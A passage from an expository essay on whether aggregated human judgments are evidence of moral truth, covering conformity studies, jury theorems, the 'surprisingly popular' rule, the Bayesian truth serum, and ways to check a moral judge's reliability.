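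Other experiments give higher figures but are harder to interpret. Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, asked 103 people in Poland to judge privately whether the person in each of 20 short stories was mainly good or mainly bad. At least two weeks later, three actors contradicted each participant's earlier judgments, and participants switched 43% of the time. When virtual-reality figures replaced the actors, the rate was 30% if participants thought people controlled the figures and 26% if they thought a computer did.

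There was no control group, so some of the switching must be ordinary inconsistency. Bocian and colleagues answer that moral judgments are fairly stable, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 over a week. But if those correlations applied to evenly divided yes-or-no answers, 15% to 20% of the answers would change without any pressure. That could account for more than half of the switching in virtual reality and over a third of the 43%.

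Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study, which had a control group and used no actors. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, they gave 2,159 people dilemmas from the Reddit forum where posters ask whether they were in the wrong. Some participants then saw what percentage of Reddit users agreed with them, without any arguments. Of these, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of the control group. Among those who weren't already fully confident, 25.9% became more confident, compared with 8.6% of the control group. A published percentage is therefore a common cause for everyone who sees it, and it can strengthen views as well as weaken them. Chen and colleagues also found that people's views weakened less when those on their own side were more certain, which could help a minority resist the majority whether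 the minority is right or wrong.

A single adviser can have a similar effect. In an experiment reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a unanimous human group influenced participants' answers to moral dilemmas most. A synthetic voice that participants took for an AI system had nearly as much influence when it gave brief reasons, but much less when it gave none. If many judges consulted the same system, its mistakes could spread to all of them, as a preacher's can.

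Discussion can also push a group in one direction. Paruzel-Czachura and her colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who discussed dilemmas together gave more utilitarian answers than they had given alone. The experiment measured only this shift, and whether discussion corrected an error or created one depends on whether utilitarianism is true.

### Is a chorus of public condemnation evidence?

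Many moral verdicts come from public statements rather than panels. The philosopher Neil Levy has defended *virtue signalling* (roughly, making public moral statements to look good), arguing in part that confident statements by many people are evidence about morality. In *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Hill and Garner reply that Condorcet's theorem can't support this argument because the speakers are not independent enough.

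Hill and Garner argue that speakers conform in two ways. Some lie to protect their reputations. In one American survey they cite, 26% of liberals said directly that they wanted to restrict immigration, but the estimate was 71% when an unobtrusive method was used. (A common method of this kind asks people only how many statements on a list they agree with, and includes the sensitive statement for only half of them.) Another survey found that about 41% of liberals and 14% of conservatives concealed opposition to affirmative action. Other speakers sincerely adopt a view because they see that most people hold it. In a study that Hill and Garner cite through a later review, 80% of participants changed their view when a group disagreed with them, and kept the new view when asked in private.

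They conclude that a consensus among virtue signallers isn't significant evidence until somebody shows that the signallers are independent, and they put the burden of proof on those who rely on the consensus. They admit that their studies don't settle how dependent the signallers are.

We can test the argument with a simple model. Suppose 40% of people publicly support the approved view whatever they think, and the other 60% say what they believe, each with an independent 0.6 probability of being right. If the approved view is right, it will get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76% support. If it is wrong, it will get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64%. A large majority supports it in either case, so the majority's existence is almost no evidence of whether the view is right, as Hill and Garner say.

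But the size of the majority is informative, because someone who knew both the 40% and the 0.6 could tell from a large enough count which case held. The surveys give some idea of how many people conceal their views, but nobody has measured how often the sincere ones are right. A public statement against the approved view is also better evidence than one in favour, because in this model only sincere people make it. Hill and Garner are therefore right about counting heads, but they don't need to require every speaker to be independent if all we want is some evidence.

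Hill and Garner's claim that stereotypical virtue signallers, whom they take to be liberals, conform more than others has weaker support. On immigration and affirmative action, the pressure was probably to give the liberal answer, so these surveys can't show that conservatives are franker in general. Bocian and colleagues' first study found no overall difference in how often liberals and conservatives conformed. Hill and Garner say their argument doesn't depend on the stereotype and applies to conservative signallers too, which is more defensible. They also have to assume that people who hide their views in an anonymous survey would hide them in public. That is plausible, but the people who choose to speak out may be those with the least to hide.

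### Do dependent opinions count for anything?

The dispute between Levy and his critics is partly about a question the philosopher Alvin Goldman raised in 2001. He described a follower who believes whatever a guru believes, however implausible it is. Once we know the guru's opinion, the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, like Eric's when he copied Jane, so a thousand such followers add no further evidence. Thomas Kelly similarly thinks that large numbers mean little when people have reached agreement by influencing one another.

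Levy accepts Goldman's point but thinks real people are almost never like the follower. Even young children, he notes, will reject an implausible claim from a parent in favour of a more plausible one from a stranger. Jennifer Lackey also argues that dependent beliefs can count as evidence, because someone who relies on another person's word can still watch for signs that it is mistaken. On this view, a congregation that accepts a sermon gives us more evidence than the preacher alone, since some of its members would have objected to a bad one.

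Followers who repeat a guru's claims can still provide strong evidence if they filter those claims independently. Suppose each follower accepts 90% of the guru's true claims and 60% of the false ones. One follower's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, but if ten followers filter independently and all agree, the combined ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

However, agreement among selective people is evidence for a claim only if they accept true claims more readily than false ones. Hill and Garner reply to Levy that politically sophisticated people often accept or dismiss information according to whether it supports their side. Such people reject many claims, but if they accept false claims that suit their side as easily as true ones, their agreement still has a ratio of 1. The same is true if the followers learned from the guru what counts as plausible. A moral teaching can influence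 how people judge that same teaching, whereas a child who disbelieves a parent's claim about the weather can look out of the window.

The philosopher Zach Barnett suggests asking how predictable the agreement was. If we could have been certain in advance that two people would agree, their shared belief counts as no more evidence than one of their beliefs alone. So we learn little when a loyal party member supports the party's new bill, and more when one opposes it. We can apply this test without knowing who is right, but we need a good idea of what each person would have said, and the part we can't predict may come from another shared influence we haven't noticed.

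### What the remedies need to know

Private polling removes the incentive to lie, but not the beliefs that people have sincerely copied from others, which may be the larger problem. According to Hill and Garner, a review of Asch-type studies found that people conformed about as much when the group would never learn their answers as when it would. In *Moral conformity and its philosophical lessons* (2020), Chituc and Sinnott-Armstrong also conclude that people often conform on moral questions because they think others know something, though the two researchers expect the resulting judgments to be unreliable. Pollsters would need to ask people before they had learned what others think. That is feasible for a new dilemma, but few adults could answer a question about abortion without already knowing other people's views.

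Asking people from several traditions can work much better than asking more people from one. Suppose a tradition's teaching on each question is right with probability 0.7. If we start at even odds, the odds in favour of its answer can't rise above 7 to 3, however many of its members we ask. If four such traditions agree and their errors are independent, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. But we need to know which traditions developed separately. Judaism, Christianity and Islam share much of their early history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated traditions. We also need a reason to think that each tradition is right more often than not.

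If we know which group each judge belongs to, we can estimate each group's teaching from its members and treat the teachings as the verdicts of a few larger judges. With three or more groups that err independently, the formula for three judges would give each group's *q*, apart from the choice between the two mirror-image solutions. With a single ideology, we can't estimate *q*. However, this method still assumes that groups, rather than individuals, err independently, so any influence that all the groups share would hide an error just as the single ideology did.

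Down-weighting judges who agree a lot is risky unless we know why they agree. Two judges with a reliability of 0.9 and independent errors agree on 82% of questions. So do two followers of the ideology whose true reliability is 0.58. A rule that penalised agreement would treat both pairs alike and reduce the influence of the best judges on the panel. The formula for the effective number of judges doesn't help, because it requires the correlation between their *errors*, not their verdicts.

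Each remedy also requires a decision about which influences to treat as distortions. Lenman (2015) argues in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology* that such decisions are mostly ethical. He would still care about children's welfare after learning that he does so because humans are mammals who raise few young. But if he learned that his unease about someone's cycling to work came from a hypnotist's suggestion, he would give it up. He thinks we must rely on other moral beliefs, such as beliefs about what deserves our attention, to say which ways of forming moral beliefs are good.

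This seems too strong for lying and copying, which an experimenter can detect by comparing what people say alone with what they say in front of others. It is much more plausible for religion and ideology. An analyst who corrects for a religious upbringing treats it like the hypnotist's suggestion, while a believer may think that upbringing is how people learn to see what is right.

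## Can the right moral answer be recovered when the majority is wrong?

Jury theorems and annotator models use only the judges' verdicts. If most judges make the same mistake on a question, the verdicts alone rarely expose it. One proposal is to also ask each judge to predict how the others will answer, which is called a *meta-prediction*. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) suggest choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people give than people predicted on average.

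Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most of the people they asked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, probably because they knew only that Philadelphia is a large and historic city. Those who said no expected to be in the minority. On average, people therefore predicted fewer votes for "no" than it received, which made it the surprisingly popular answer.

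For a yes-or-no question, let *V* be the share of judges who answer "yes" and *M* the average of their predictions of *V*. The rule is to choose "yes" if *V* is greater than *M* and "no" if *V* is smaller. An answer with 30% support can therefore win if the judges predicted, on average, that it would get less.

Asking people how sure they are can't replace the predictions. On the Philadelphia question, both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also built a simple model in which this question gets the same votes and the same levels of confidence as the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, even though the correct answer is no for Philadelphia and yes for Columbia.

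| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | no | yes |
| Starting odds of "yes", from common knowledge | 7 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Share who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Share who would vote "yes" if the other answer were correct | 95% | 17% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of "yes" | 81% | 42% |

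Someone who saw only the votes and confidence levels would have to give both questions the same answer. The predictions make it possible to tell the questions apart, because 67% is lower than predicted for one and higher than predicted for the other.

### Why people underestimate the correct answer

The theorem behind the rule makes several assumptions about the judges:

- They share a prior, meaning that they all start from the same probabilities for the possible answers.
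- Each has some private evidence, which is conditionally independent of everyone else's.
- Each knows how common every kind of evidence would be if a given answer were right.
- Each votes honestly, choosing an answer when its probability passes a set cutoff (normally 1/2), and works out the predictions correctly.

If there are very many such judges and they don't all vote correctly, on average they will underestimate the share of votes for the correct answer.

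The first of the proof's three steps is that an answer gets more votes if it is right than if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of its vote share if right to its vote share if wrong equals the odds that it is right given that someone voted for it, divided by the starting odds. This ratio is above 1 because people who vote for an answer have evidence that makes it seem more probable to them than it does to people who vote against it.

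Second, each judge's prediction is a weighted average of those two vote shares. If *P* is the probability that the judge gives to an answer,

prediction = *P* × (share of votes if it is right) + (1 − *P*) × (share of votes if it is wrong)

Suppose 40% of people would say "no" if Philadelphia were not the capital of Pennsylvania, and 10% would say "no" if it were. A judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that "no" is right predicts that 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19% of people will say "no".

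Third, "no" is right, so the actual vote for it is 40%. Nobody can predict more than that, and anyone with doubts will predict less, so the average prediction must be below 40%.

The judges don't need to be right more often than not, which is an advantage over Condorcet's theorem. But they need to know what share of people would vote "yes" if the answer were "yes", and what share would if it were "no". Those two shares describe the crowd's reliability, so the analyst can avoid making assumptions about it only because the judges already know it.

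The rule tolerates some departures from this ideal. It gives the same result if people simply predict the vote under whichever answer they find more likely. People who find the prediction too hard and say 50% pull the result towards the majority's answer. But Prelec and colleagues note that the rule can't make up for poor evidence. If the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be false.

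### How well the rule works on factual questions

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items in four subjects:

- **State capitals.** Three groups of 32 to 51 people judged 50 statements, each naming a state's largest city as its capital.
- **General knowledge.** Thirty-nine online workers judged 80 statements, such as "Japan has the world's highest life expectancy".
- **Skin lesions.** Twenty-five dermatologists judged from photographs whether lesions were malignant.
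- **Art prices.** Twenty art professionals and 20 MIT students estimated the prices of 90 artworks.

Across all items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people usually predicted a nearly even split and the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

The choice of questions probably favoured the rule. People easily mistake a state's largest city for its capital, and the researchers picked the general-knowledge statements so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. The rule would have fewer mistakes to correct on questions where the majority is usually right.

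The art study shows how the rule handles shared information. Most artworks are cheap, so people who don't recognise a piece tend to guess a low price, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as worth more than $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

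The "surprisingly popular" rule has given weaker results in tests on future events. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three new studies and describes an earlier one in which people predicted the winners of American football games. In that earlier study, the rule did worse than a simple majority vote among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable.

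| What people predicted | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Football, best scorers on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| US elections, everyone | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| US elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| US elections, best scorers on a quiz | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
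| Basketball, mostly fans | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

Among people with proven knowledge, the rule outperformed the other methods, but only narrowly. In the basketball study, it got 6.5 more games right than the majority out of 465, counting a tie as half a game. The statistical forecasting website FiveThirtyEight beat all three methods in every study. Small studies could easily miss a real advantage, though. When Prelec and colleagues simulated 30 ideal judges answering 50 questions, the rule's lead was statistically significant only about 40% of the time.

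The results for experts make the rule harder to apply to moral questions. People who merely described themselves as experts on elections did badly under the rule, while those who did well on a quiz did better. We can write a quiz on politics or basketball because we know the answers, but to write one on right and wrong we would already need the moral answers we are trying to find.

### Rewarding honest answers

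The rule grew out of an earlier idea of Prelec's for paying people to answer honestly when nobody can check what they say. In his *Bayesian truth serum* (2004), people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Each person's score is

log(actual share for their answer ÷ average predicted share for it) + α × sum over all answers of [actual share × log(their predicted share ÷ actual share)]

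The average in the first part is a geometric mean, and α is a positive number that sets how much accurate predictions matter. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose 30% of a panel call an act wrong and everyone predicted that 20% would. With natural logarithms, people who answered "wrong" get log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 for their answer, and the others get log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. Everyone also loses 0.03 × α for the inaccurate prediction.

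Answering honestly is the best strategy because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* describes the well-known tendency of people to expect more agreement with their own answer than others expect. Psychologists call this the *false consensus effect*, but it is reasonable to treat oneself as a sample of one. If Jane thinks that reading a child's diary is wrong, she should expect that view to be more common than people who don't hold it predict. She should therefore expect the answer she really believes to exceed the predictions by the most. Prelec's abstract, reprinted in The Noisy Channel's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Bayesian Truth Serum* (2010), claims that scoring answers against predictions removes all bias in favour of consensus.

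The argument assumes a large group with a shared prior, in which everyone else answers honestly. Even then, the serum rewards people for saying what they believe, whether or not it is true. It could encourage people to reveal unpopular moral views they would otherwise hide, but it wouldn't correct mistaken views that they sincerely hold.

The Bayesian truth serum may not do much to reveal hidden views either. Experimental philosophers, who survey people's intuitions, can't pay participants for correct answers, so the serum seemed a promising substitute. But *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, by Schoenegger and Verheyen, found no significant difference between the answers of people given this incentive and those of people given none, failing to replicate Schoenegger's earlier result.

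### Weighting judges by their predictions

Meta-predictions can also help decide how much weight each judge should get on a single question, without the long record of verdicts that the Dawid–Skene model needs. Prelec and colleagues have a version for questions with several possible answers, where more than one answer can beat its prediction. It multiplies the share of votes for an answer *k* by the following weight:

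weight of *k* = sum over answers *i* of (share for *i* predicted by *k* voters ÷ share for *k* predicted by *i* voters)

In the model of the Philadelphia question, "yes" voters predict that 1/7 of people will vote "no", and "no" voters predict that 5/7 will vote "yes". A "no" vote therefore has a weight of 1 + (5/7)/(1/7) = 6, while a "yes" vote has a weight of 1 + (1/7)/(5/7) = 1.2. After weighting, "no" beats "yes" by 2 to 0.8. An answer's votes get a high weight if the people who chose it expect many others to disagree, and those others expect few people to choose it.

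Other researchers have used similar ideas for numerical estimates and probabilities. Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed "pivoting", which moves the average estimate away from the average prediction of what others will say. If judges rate an act's badness at 30 on average and expect an average of 20, the simplest version gives 40. Marcellin Martinie, Tom Wilkening and Piers Howe proposed weighting each judge by how far their own probability is from the average they expect others to give, on the assumption that someone with special information will know that most people lack it. Goel, Reeves and Pennock designed a payment scheme that rewards honesty and adjusts for how well informed each expert is, without needing known answers. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the rule to rankings, where asking for full predictions quickly becomes impractical because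 ten acts can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways.

All of these methods give extra influence to people who know their view is unusual. This makes sense when unusual views usually come from extra information, but moral fanatics also know their views are unusual. If Jane thinks an act is 60% likely to be wrong and expects others to say 50%, her weight under the distance rule is 0.1. A fanatic who is certain the act is wrong and expects others to say 20% gets a weight of 0.8.

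### Applying the rule to a moral question

Suppose 30% of people say it is wrong to read a teenage child's diary, but people predicted, on average, that 20% would say so. The surprisingly popular answer is "wrong", although 70% of people disagree with it.

The theorem supports this verdict only if the judges know roughly how many people would condemn reading the diary if it were wrong, and how many would if it weren't. For state capitals, people can get a sense of this from other states, because they know that some large cities are capitals, that others aren't, and that people often mix them up. We have no similar list of difficult moral cases with known answers that would show how people vote when an act is wrong and when it isn't. Uncontroversial cases such as murder don't help much, because nearly everyone gets them right.

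Without that knowledge, a gap between the vote and the prediction may only mean that people are bad at guessing what others think. For example, a small sect might teach that it is wrong to cut one's hair on a Friday. If 5% of people believe this and the average prediction is 2%, the rule selects the doctrine. The weighted version also selects it if members expect 90% of people to disagree with them and outsiders expect 2% to agree with the sect, because each member's vote then counts about 45 times as much as an outsider's.

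Because the minority is so small, the result depends almost entirely on the outsiders' guess. If members predict 10% and outsiders predict 5%, the average is 5.25% and the doctrine loses. The rule therefore favours the sect if outsiders underestimate its size, and publishing a membership figure could change the verdict without anyone learning more about whether the doctrine is right.

The same thing can happen to the question about the diary. If a newspaper reports that 30% of people condemned reading it, people will probably predict about 30% in the next survey, and the answer will no longer be surprisingly popular. Ideal judges would know what a 30% vote implied about the right answer, so they would work it out from the report and change their votes. Real judges of a moral question could not make that inference.

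Someone who wants "wrong" to win can also manipulate the rule by reporting a lower prediction for that answer than they believe. Prelec and colleagues recommend the truth serum as a safeguard on controversial topics, but the evidence that it changes people's answers is weak.

### When people misjudge a norm

In *pluralistic ignorance*, many people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others accept it. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found an example in Saudi Arabia. The vast majority of the young married men they surveyed privately supported letting women work outside the home, but substantially underestimated how many others did. The researchers told some of the men the true level of support, and those men became more willing to help their wives look for work.

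Suppose 80% of a group of men support women's right to work, but the men predict on average that only 60% do. The rule selects the view that women should be allowed to work. Most readers will agree with that answer, but the 20-point gap measures how much the men underestimated one another's support. People may have been afraid to speak openly, or opponents may have been louder.

The rule would treat a morally worse case the same way. In a hypothetical town, 80% of people privately think it is fine to cheat foreigners, but most keep quiet because they believe their neighbours disapprove. They predict that 60% will say it is fine. The rule selects the view that cheating foreigners is fine. The numbers are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to identify the moral difference between the cases.

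A correct estimate of a hidden norm can still be very useful even if the surprisingly popular answer is false. The Saudi men changed what they did when they learned what other men thought.

### What philosophers predict about one another

There seems to be no published test of the rule on judgments of whether acts are right or wrong. The *Bayesian Truth Serum* page of Prelec's laboratory at MIT lists projects on art, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. The closest thing to a moral application comes from a survey of professional philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy.

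Bourget and Chalmers, in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, report that 931 philosophers at 99 leading departments answered 30 questions, and 216 of them also predicted the results. Their predictions were often poor. For example, they expected about 68% of those who took a side to call aesthetic value subjective, but only about 45% did.

In *Majoritarian Philosophy*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson used four signs of philosophical truth: the most popular answer among all respondents, the most popular among professors, the most popular among specialists, and the surprisingly popular answer. He leaned towards moral anti-realism, but all four signs favoured moral realism. About 56% of the professors accepted or leaned towards realism and 28% towards anti-realism, while their colleagues had predicted a fairly close result. Hanson concluded that he should seriously consider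 changing his mind.

Realism was already the most popular view, so the rule gave him the same answer as a simple count. The same is true of the survey's other moral questions. Philosophers underestimated the support for the view that moral judgments express beliefs, and for diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but both were already majority views. They expected consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter) to be the leading moral theory, but deontology led by 26% to 24%. On moral motivation, their predictions were almost exactly right. The rule overturned the more popular answer on only two of the 30 questions, favouring rationalism about knowledge and non-physicalism about the mind.

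It is also doubtful that the theorem applies here, because philosophers would need to agree on how many of their colleagues would be moral realists if realism were false, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that. Bourget and Chalmers treat the predictions as beliefs about the profession. People who expected a close split may have met or read a disproportionate number of anti-realists.

PhilPapers planned no prediction exercise for its 2020 survey because the first results had become so well known. As with the newspaper report, once philosophers know how their colleagues voted, the gap between votes and predictions can close even if nobody has a better argument for or against realism.

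### Where the method could help

According to PsyPost, Seung has called the method elitist because it is designed to find people with expert knowledge. It therefore best suits moral questions that depend on a specialised non-moral fact.

Suppose most people in a town think it is fine to keep extra change that a cashier hands over by mistake, because the shop can afford the loss. A minority have worked on a till and know that local shops make cashiers repay any shortage from their wages, so they say that keeping the money is wrong. They also know that most customers have never heard of the practice. If 30% of people say "wrong" and people predicted on average that 20% would, the case is a lot like Philadelphia. People can also sensibly guess how the vote would differ if shops didn't do this, because they know roughly how many of their neighbours have worked in shops.

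The inference depends on a moral premise that nearly everyone in the town accepts, that it is wrong to keep money at a low-paid worker's expense. The predictions give us no evidence for that premise. If people disagree about it, the extra votes for "wrong" might come from a stricter moral code, as in the sect example.

In a case like this it is usually better to survey people directly on the factual question of whether cashiers have to repay shortages. Someone can then check the rule's answer by calling a few shops. The surprisingly popular moral verdict is still useful as a sign that a minority may know something relevant. If they do, most of the others should change their minds when they hear the fact. Members of the sect could also explain why they don't cut their hair on Fridays, but they would first have to persuade people of the doctrine.

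## Can a moral judge's reliability be checked without knowing the right answers?

Researchers can use a quiz on politics or basketball to find out whose predictions deserve extra weight, because they know the answers. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath, a Princeton philosopher, whether anything similar could identify a moral expert. She compared the problem with choosing a weather app. We can find out which of two apps is better by looking outside to see whether it is raining, without knowing any meteorology. But when Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, give opposite verdicts on an act, we can only compare them with our own moral judgment, which may be worse than theirs.

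*Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) quotes an earlier paper by McGrath, which says we lack an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on whose moral judgment is reliable. The people who most need a moral adviser therefore have trouble choosing one. Someone with a bad sense of direction can still notice which friend always reaches the destination, but someone with bad moral judgment will probably pick advisers who share his mistakes.

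McGrath thinks that moral judges get some feedback, though it is less direct than what weather forecasters get. Social unrest, for example, is some evidence that a society is unjust. But a society can also be calm because its rulers have silenced their critics, and people may riot to protect an unfair privilege, so interpreting this feedback requires moral judgment.

### Contradictions

We can detect some errors without any answer key, because two contradictory verdicts can't both be right. Suppose Jane and Eric answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 30 of them. On each of those 30, exactly one of them is right. On the other 70, at best both are right. Together they have given at most 30 + 140 = 170 right answers out of 200, so their average reliability on those questions is at most 85%. If they disagree on a share *d* of the questions, then

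*d*/2 ≤ average reliability ≤ 1 − *d*/2

| Share of questions on which two judges disagree | Lowest possible average reliability | Highest possible average reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 15% | 85% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Sinhababu points out in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions* that contradictions between judges raise the minimum possible value of their average reliability as well as lowering the maximum. Agreement does neither, since two judges who agree on everything could be right every time or wrong every time. Annotator models can infer more from agreement only by assuming that judges' errors are independent. The limits apply only to the average, so one judge could be right every time and the other 70% of the time.

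A larger group's average reliability is highest if the majority is always right, so it can't exceed the average share of judges in the majority. In the opening example of five judges and four acts, the majorities were three, four, four and three, so the judges' average reliability on those acts was between 30% and 70%. Likewise, the leading moral theory in the PhilPapers survey had only 26% support, so whichever of the named theories is correct, at least 74% of the philosophers didn't choose it.

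One person's beliefs can also contradict each other. Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, discusses four claims about a runaway trolley that will kill 20 people:

- We must divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person.
- We must not stop it by pushing a man off a bridge into its path.
- If both of those claims are true, there is a morally relevant difference between the two cases.
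- There is no such difference.

All four have some appeal, but they can't all be true, so anyone who believes them all is right about at most three.

Killoren solves this by rejecting the third claim. He suggests that in each case we may be obliged to kill the one person and also obliged not to. If such dilemmas exist, a judge who says "you must" and another who says "you must not" could both be right. So the contradiction test also relies on a minimal moral premise about which verdicts exclude each other.

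The test also assumes that the judges are answering the same question and that it has one right answer for all of them. If each community has its own answers, Jane and Eric can disagree without either being mistaken. But a person who gives two different answers to the same question has made a mistake even by their own standard, unless that standard has changed. The correlations that Bocian and colleagues reported would imply that 15% to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts change within a week, if the verdicts are split evenly between yes and no. People's average reliability over the two occasions could then be at most 90% to 92.5%.

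Experimenters can also change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdicts change. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of such evidence, describes a 2005 experiment in which Wheatley and Haidt induced disgust in people who were reading about a blameless man named Dan. About a third of them judged Dan morally suspect. If none of them would have condemned him in a normal mood, their average reliability about him across the two moods is at most 83%. This single experiment used a story in which any condemnation was a mistake, so it is weak evidence about everyday verdicts.

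Philosophers disagree about how much the effects of wording and context matter. Sinhababu notes that Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has used them to question moral intuitions, and that Joanna Demaree-Cotton has criticised this argument. The size of an effect matters more than its existence. If rewording a question reverses one verdict in ten, average reliability across the two wordings can still be as high as 95%.

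Sinhababu draws a stronger conclusion from contradictions between cultures, many of which have accepted genocide or slavery. He argues that if one psychological process produces so many conflicting moral beliefs, we should distrust it even where everyone agrees. Similarly, he argues, if one process produces all religious beliefs, Christians who reject many Hindu beliefs have reason to doubt the virgin birth, even if no Hindu text denies it.

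He sets aside disputes that come only from non-moral beliefs, such as whether a medical treatment is safe. But his argument still works only if the process is about equally reliable on disputed and undisputed questions. People may disagree mostly about the hardest questions, in which case their errors about abortion would be weak evidence of how well they judge promises.

### A track record on other questions

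We could also check a judge on non-moral questions and assume that the result carries over to moral ones. Sinhababu's method is to sort beliefs by the psychological process that produces them, measure how often each process is right, and apply that rate to the moral beliefs the process produces.

He defends the method with two examples. Ed knows that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investments and love. He also believes that future doctors will revive his frozen head, and his friends say this is wishful thinking too. It would be silly for Ed to reply that wishful thinking has never misled him about frozen heads. Galileo's telescope shows that reliability can carry over too. It was reliable about distant things on Earth, so astronomers had good reason to trust it about Jupiter's moons. In 1676, Ole Rømer used a telescope to time an eclipse of one of those moons and estimated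 the speed of light to within 30%, centuries before any spacecraft could confirm that the moons were there.

Sinhababu's moral example is about large numbers. People often place a million about halfway between a thousand and a billion on a number line, although it belongs very close to the thousand. In a separate study, three groups said how much they would pay to save seabirds from an oil spill.

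| Birds saved | Median offer |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

If the same mental process produces both results, its failure on the number line is a reason to distrust our moral judgments about very large harms. This is a plausible use of the method, because anyone can check the number line. But offers of money aren't quite moral verdicts, and people may have offered what they could afford. Calling the flat offers a moral mistake also requires the moral premise that the deaths of 200,000 birds are much worse than the deaths of 2,000, though few people would deny it.

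The method can also raise our confidence in a judge. Sinhababu notes that people are very reliable about some features of their own experience, such as how loud a sound seems. If the same introspection leads them to believe that pleasure is good, that belief is probably true as well. If, in addition, all other basic moral beliefs come from emotional reactions that conflict across cultures, he thinks the evidence would favour hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good. He offers this only as an illustration.

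We may learn from introspection only that pleasure is pleasant and that we want it to continue. Concluding that it is good takes a further step. Discrediting the emotional process also wouldn't show that the beliefs it produces are false. If a process is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, the fact that it produces the belief that honesty matters for its own sake doesn't change how likely that belief is to be true, but hedonism requires the belief to be false.

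The philosopher Selim Berker raised a general objection in 2009 to arguments that used brain research to support utilitarian conclusions. Sinhababu quotes his claim that such arguments either "rely on a shoddy inference" or depend on moral intuitions about which features of a case matter. If they depend on those intuitions, the brain research adds nothing. Sinhababu replies that his own inference is ordinary induction, which everyone uses, and needs no moral assumptions.

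Sinhababu's reply is good in cases like Ed's, but he admits that the method would sometimes fail. Some psychologists think that the process we use to recognise other people as agents also leads us to believe in gods. If they are right and there are no gods, a process that is excellent on questions we can check goes wrong on some that we can't. We would need to know whether moral questions are more like questions about Jupiter's moons or questions about gods, and later observations can't settle whether our moral judgments are reliable, as they did for the telescope.

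It is also unclear which track record applies. If people's disagreements about sex come from disgust, we could look at the reliability of disgust about sex, of disgust in general, or of all emotions. Each choice could give a different figure, and Sinhababu leaves the question to future research.

The inference is safest for the factual part of a verdict. Suppose it is wrong to read a child's diary if the child would be badly hurt and the hurt outweighs the parent's worry. Researchers could ask children how they felt and find that Jane predicts this correctly 85% of the time. Suppose she weighs the hurt correctly with probability *m*, her two kinds of error are independent, and either error alone reverses her verdict. Her reliability is then

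0.85*m* + 0.15(1 − *m*)

The judge's overall reliability is 85% if her moral weighing is perfect and 50% if it is no better than chance. The factual check shows that she can't do better than 85%, but we can't tell how close she comes to that without knowing *m*, the reliability of her moral weighing.

### Good conditions for judging

We could examine the conditions in which a judge reached a verdict instead of testing the judge. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a donated kidney. He was groggy, couldn't review the patients' charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others.

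Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg list ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion and bias as common sources of moral error. They argue that people themselves see these as flaws, since most people mention them when criticising others' moral judgments. So we can correct for them without imposing a standard that the judges reject.

Better information can change verdicts. Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court held that Americans would find the death penalty unacceptable if they knew more about it, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study that supported his claim. When informed and uninformed verdicts conflict, at least one is mistaken, and it is reasonable to suspect the uninformed one.

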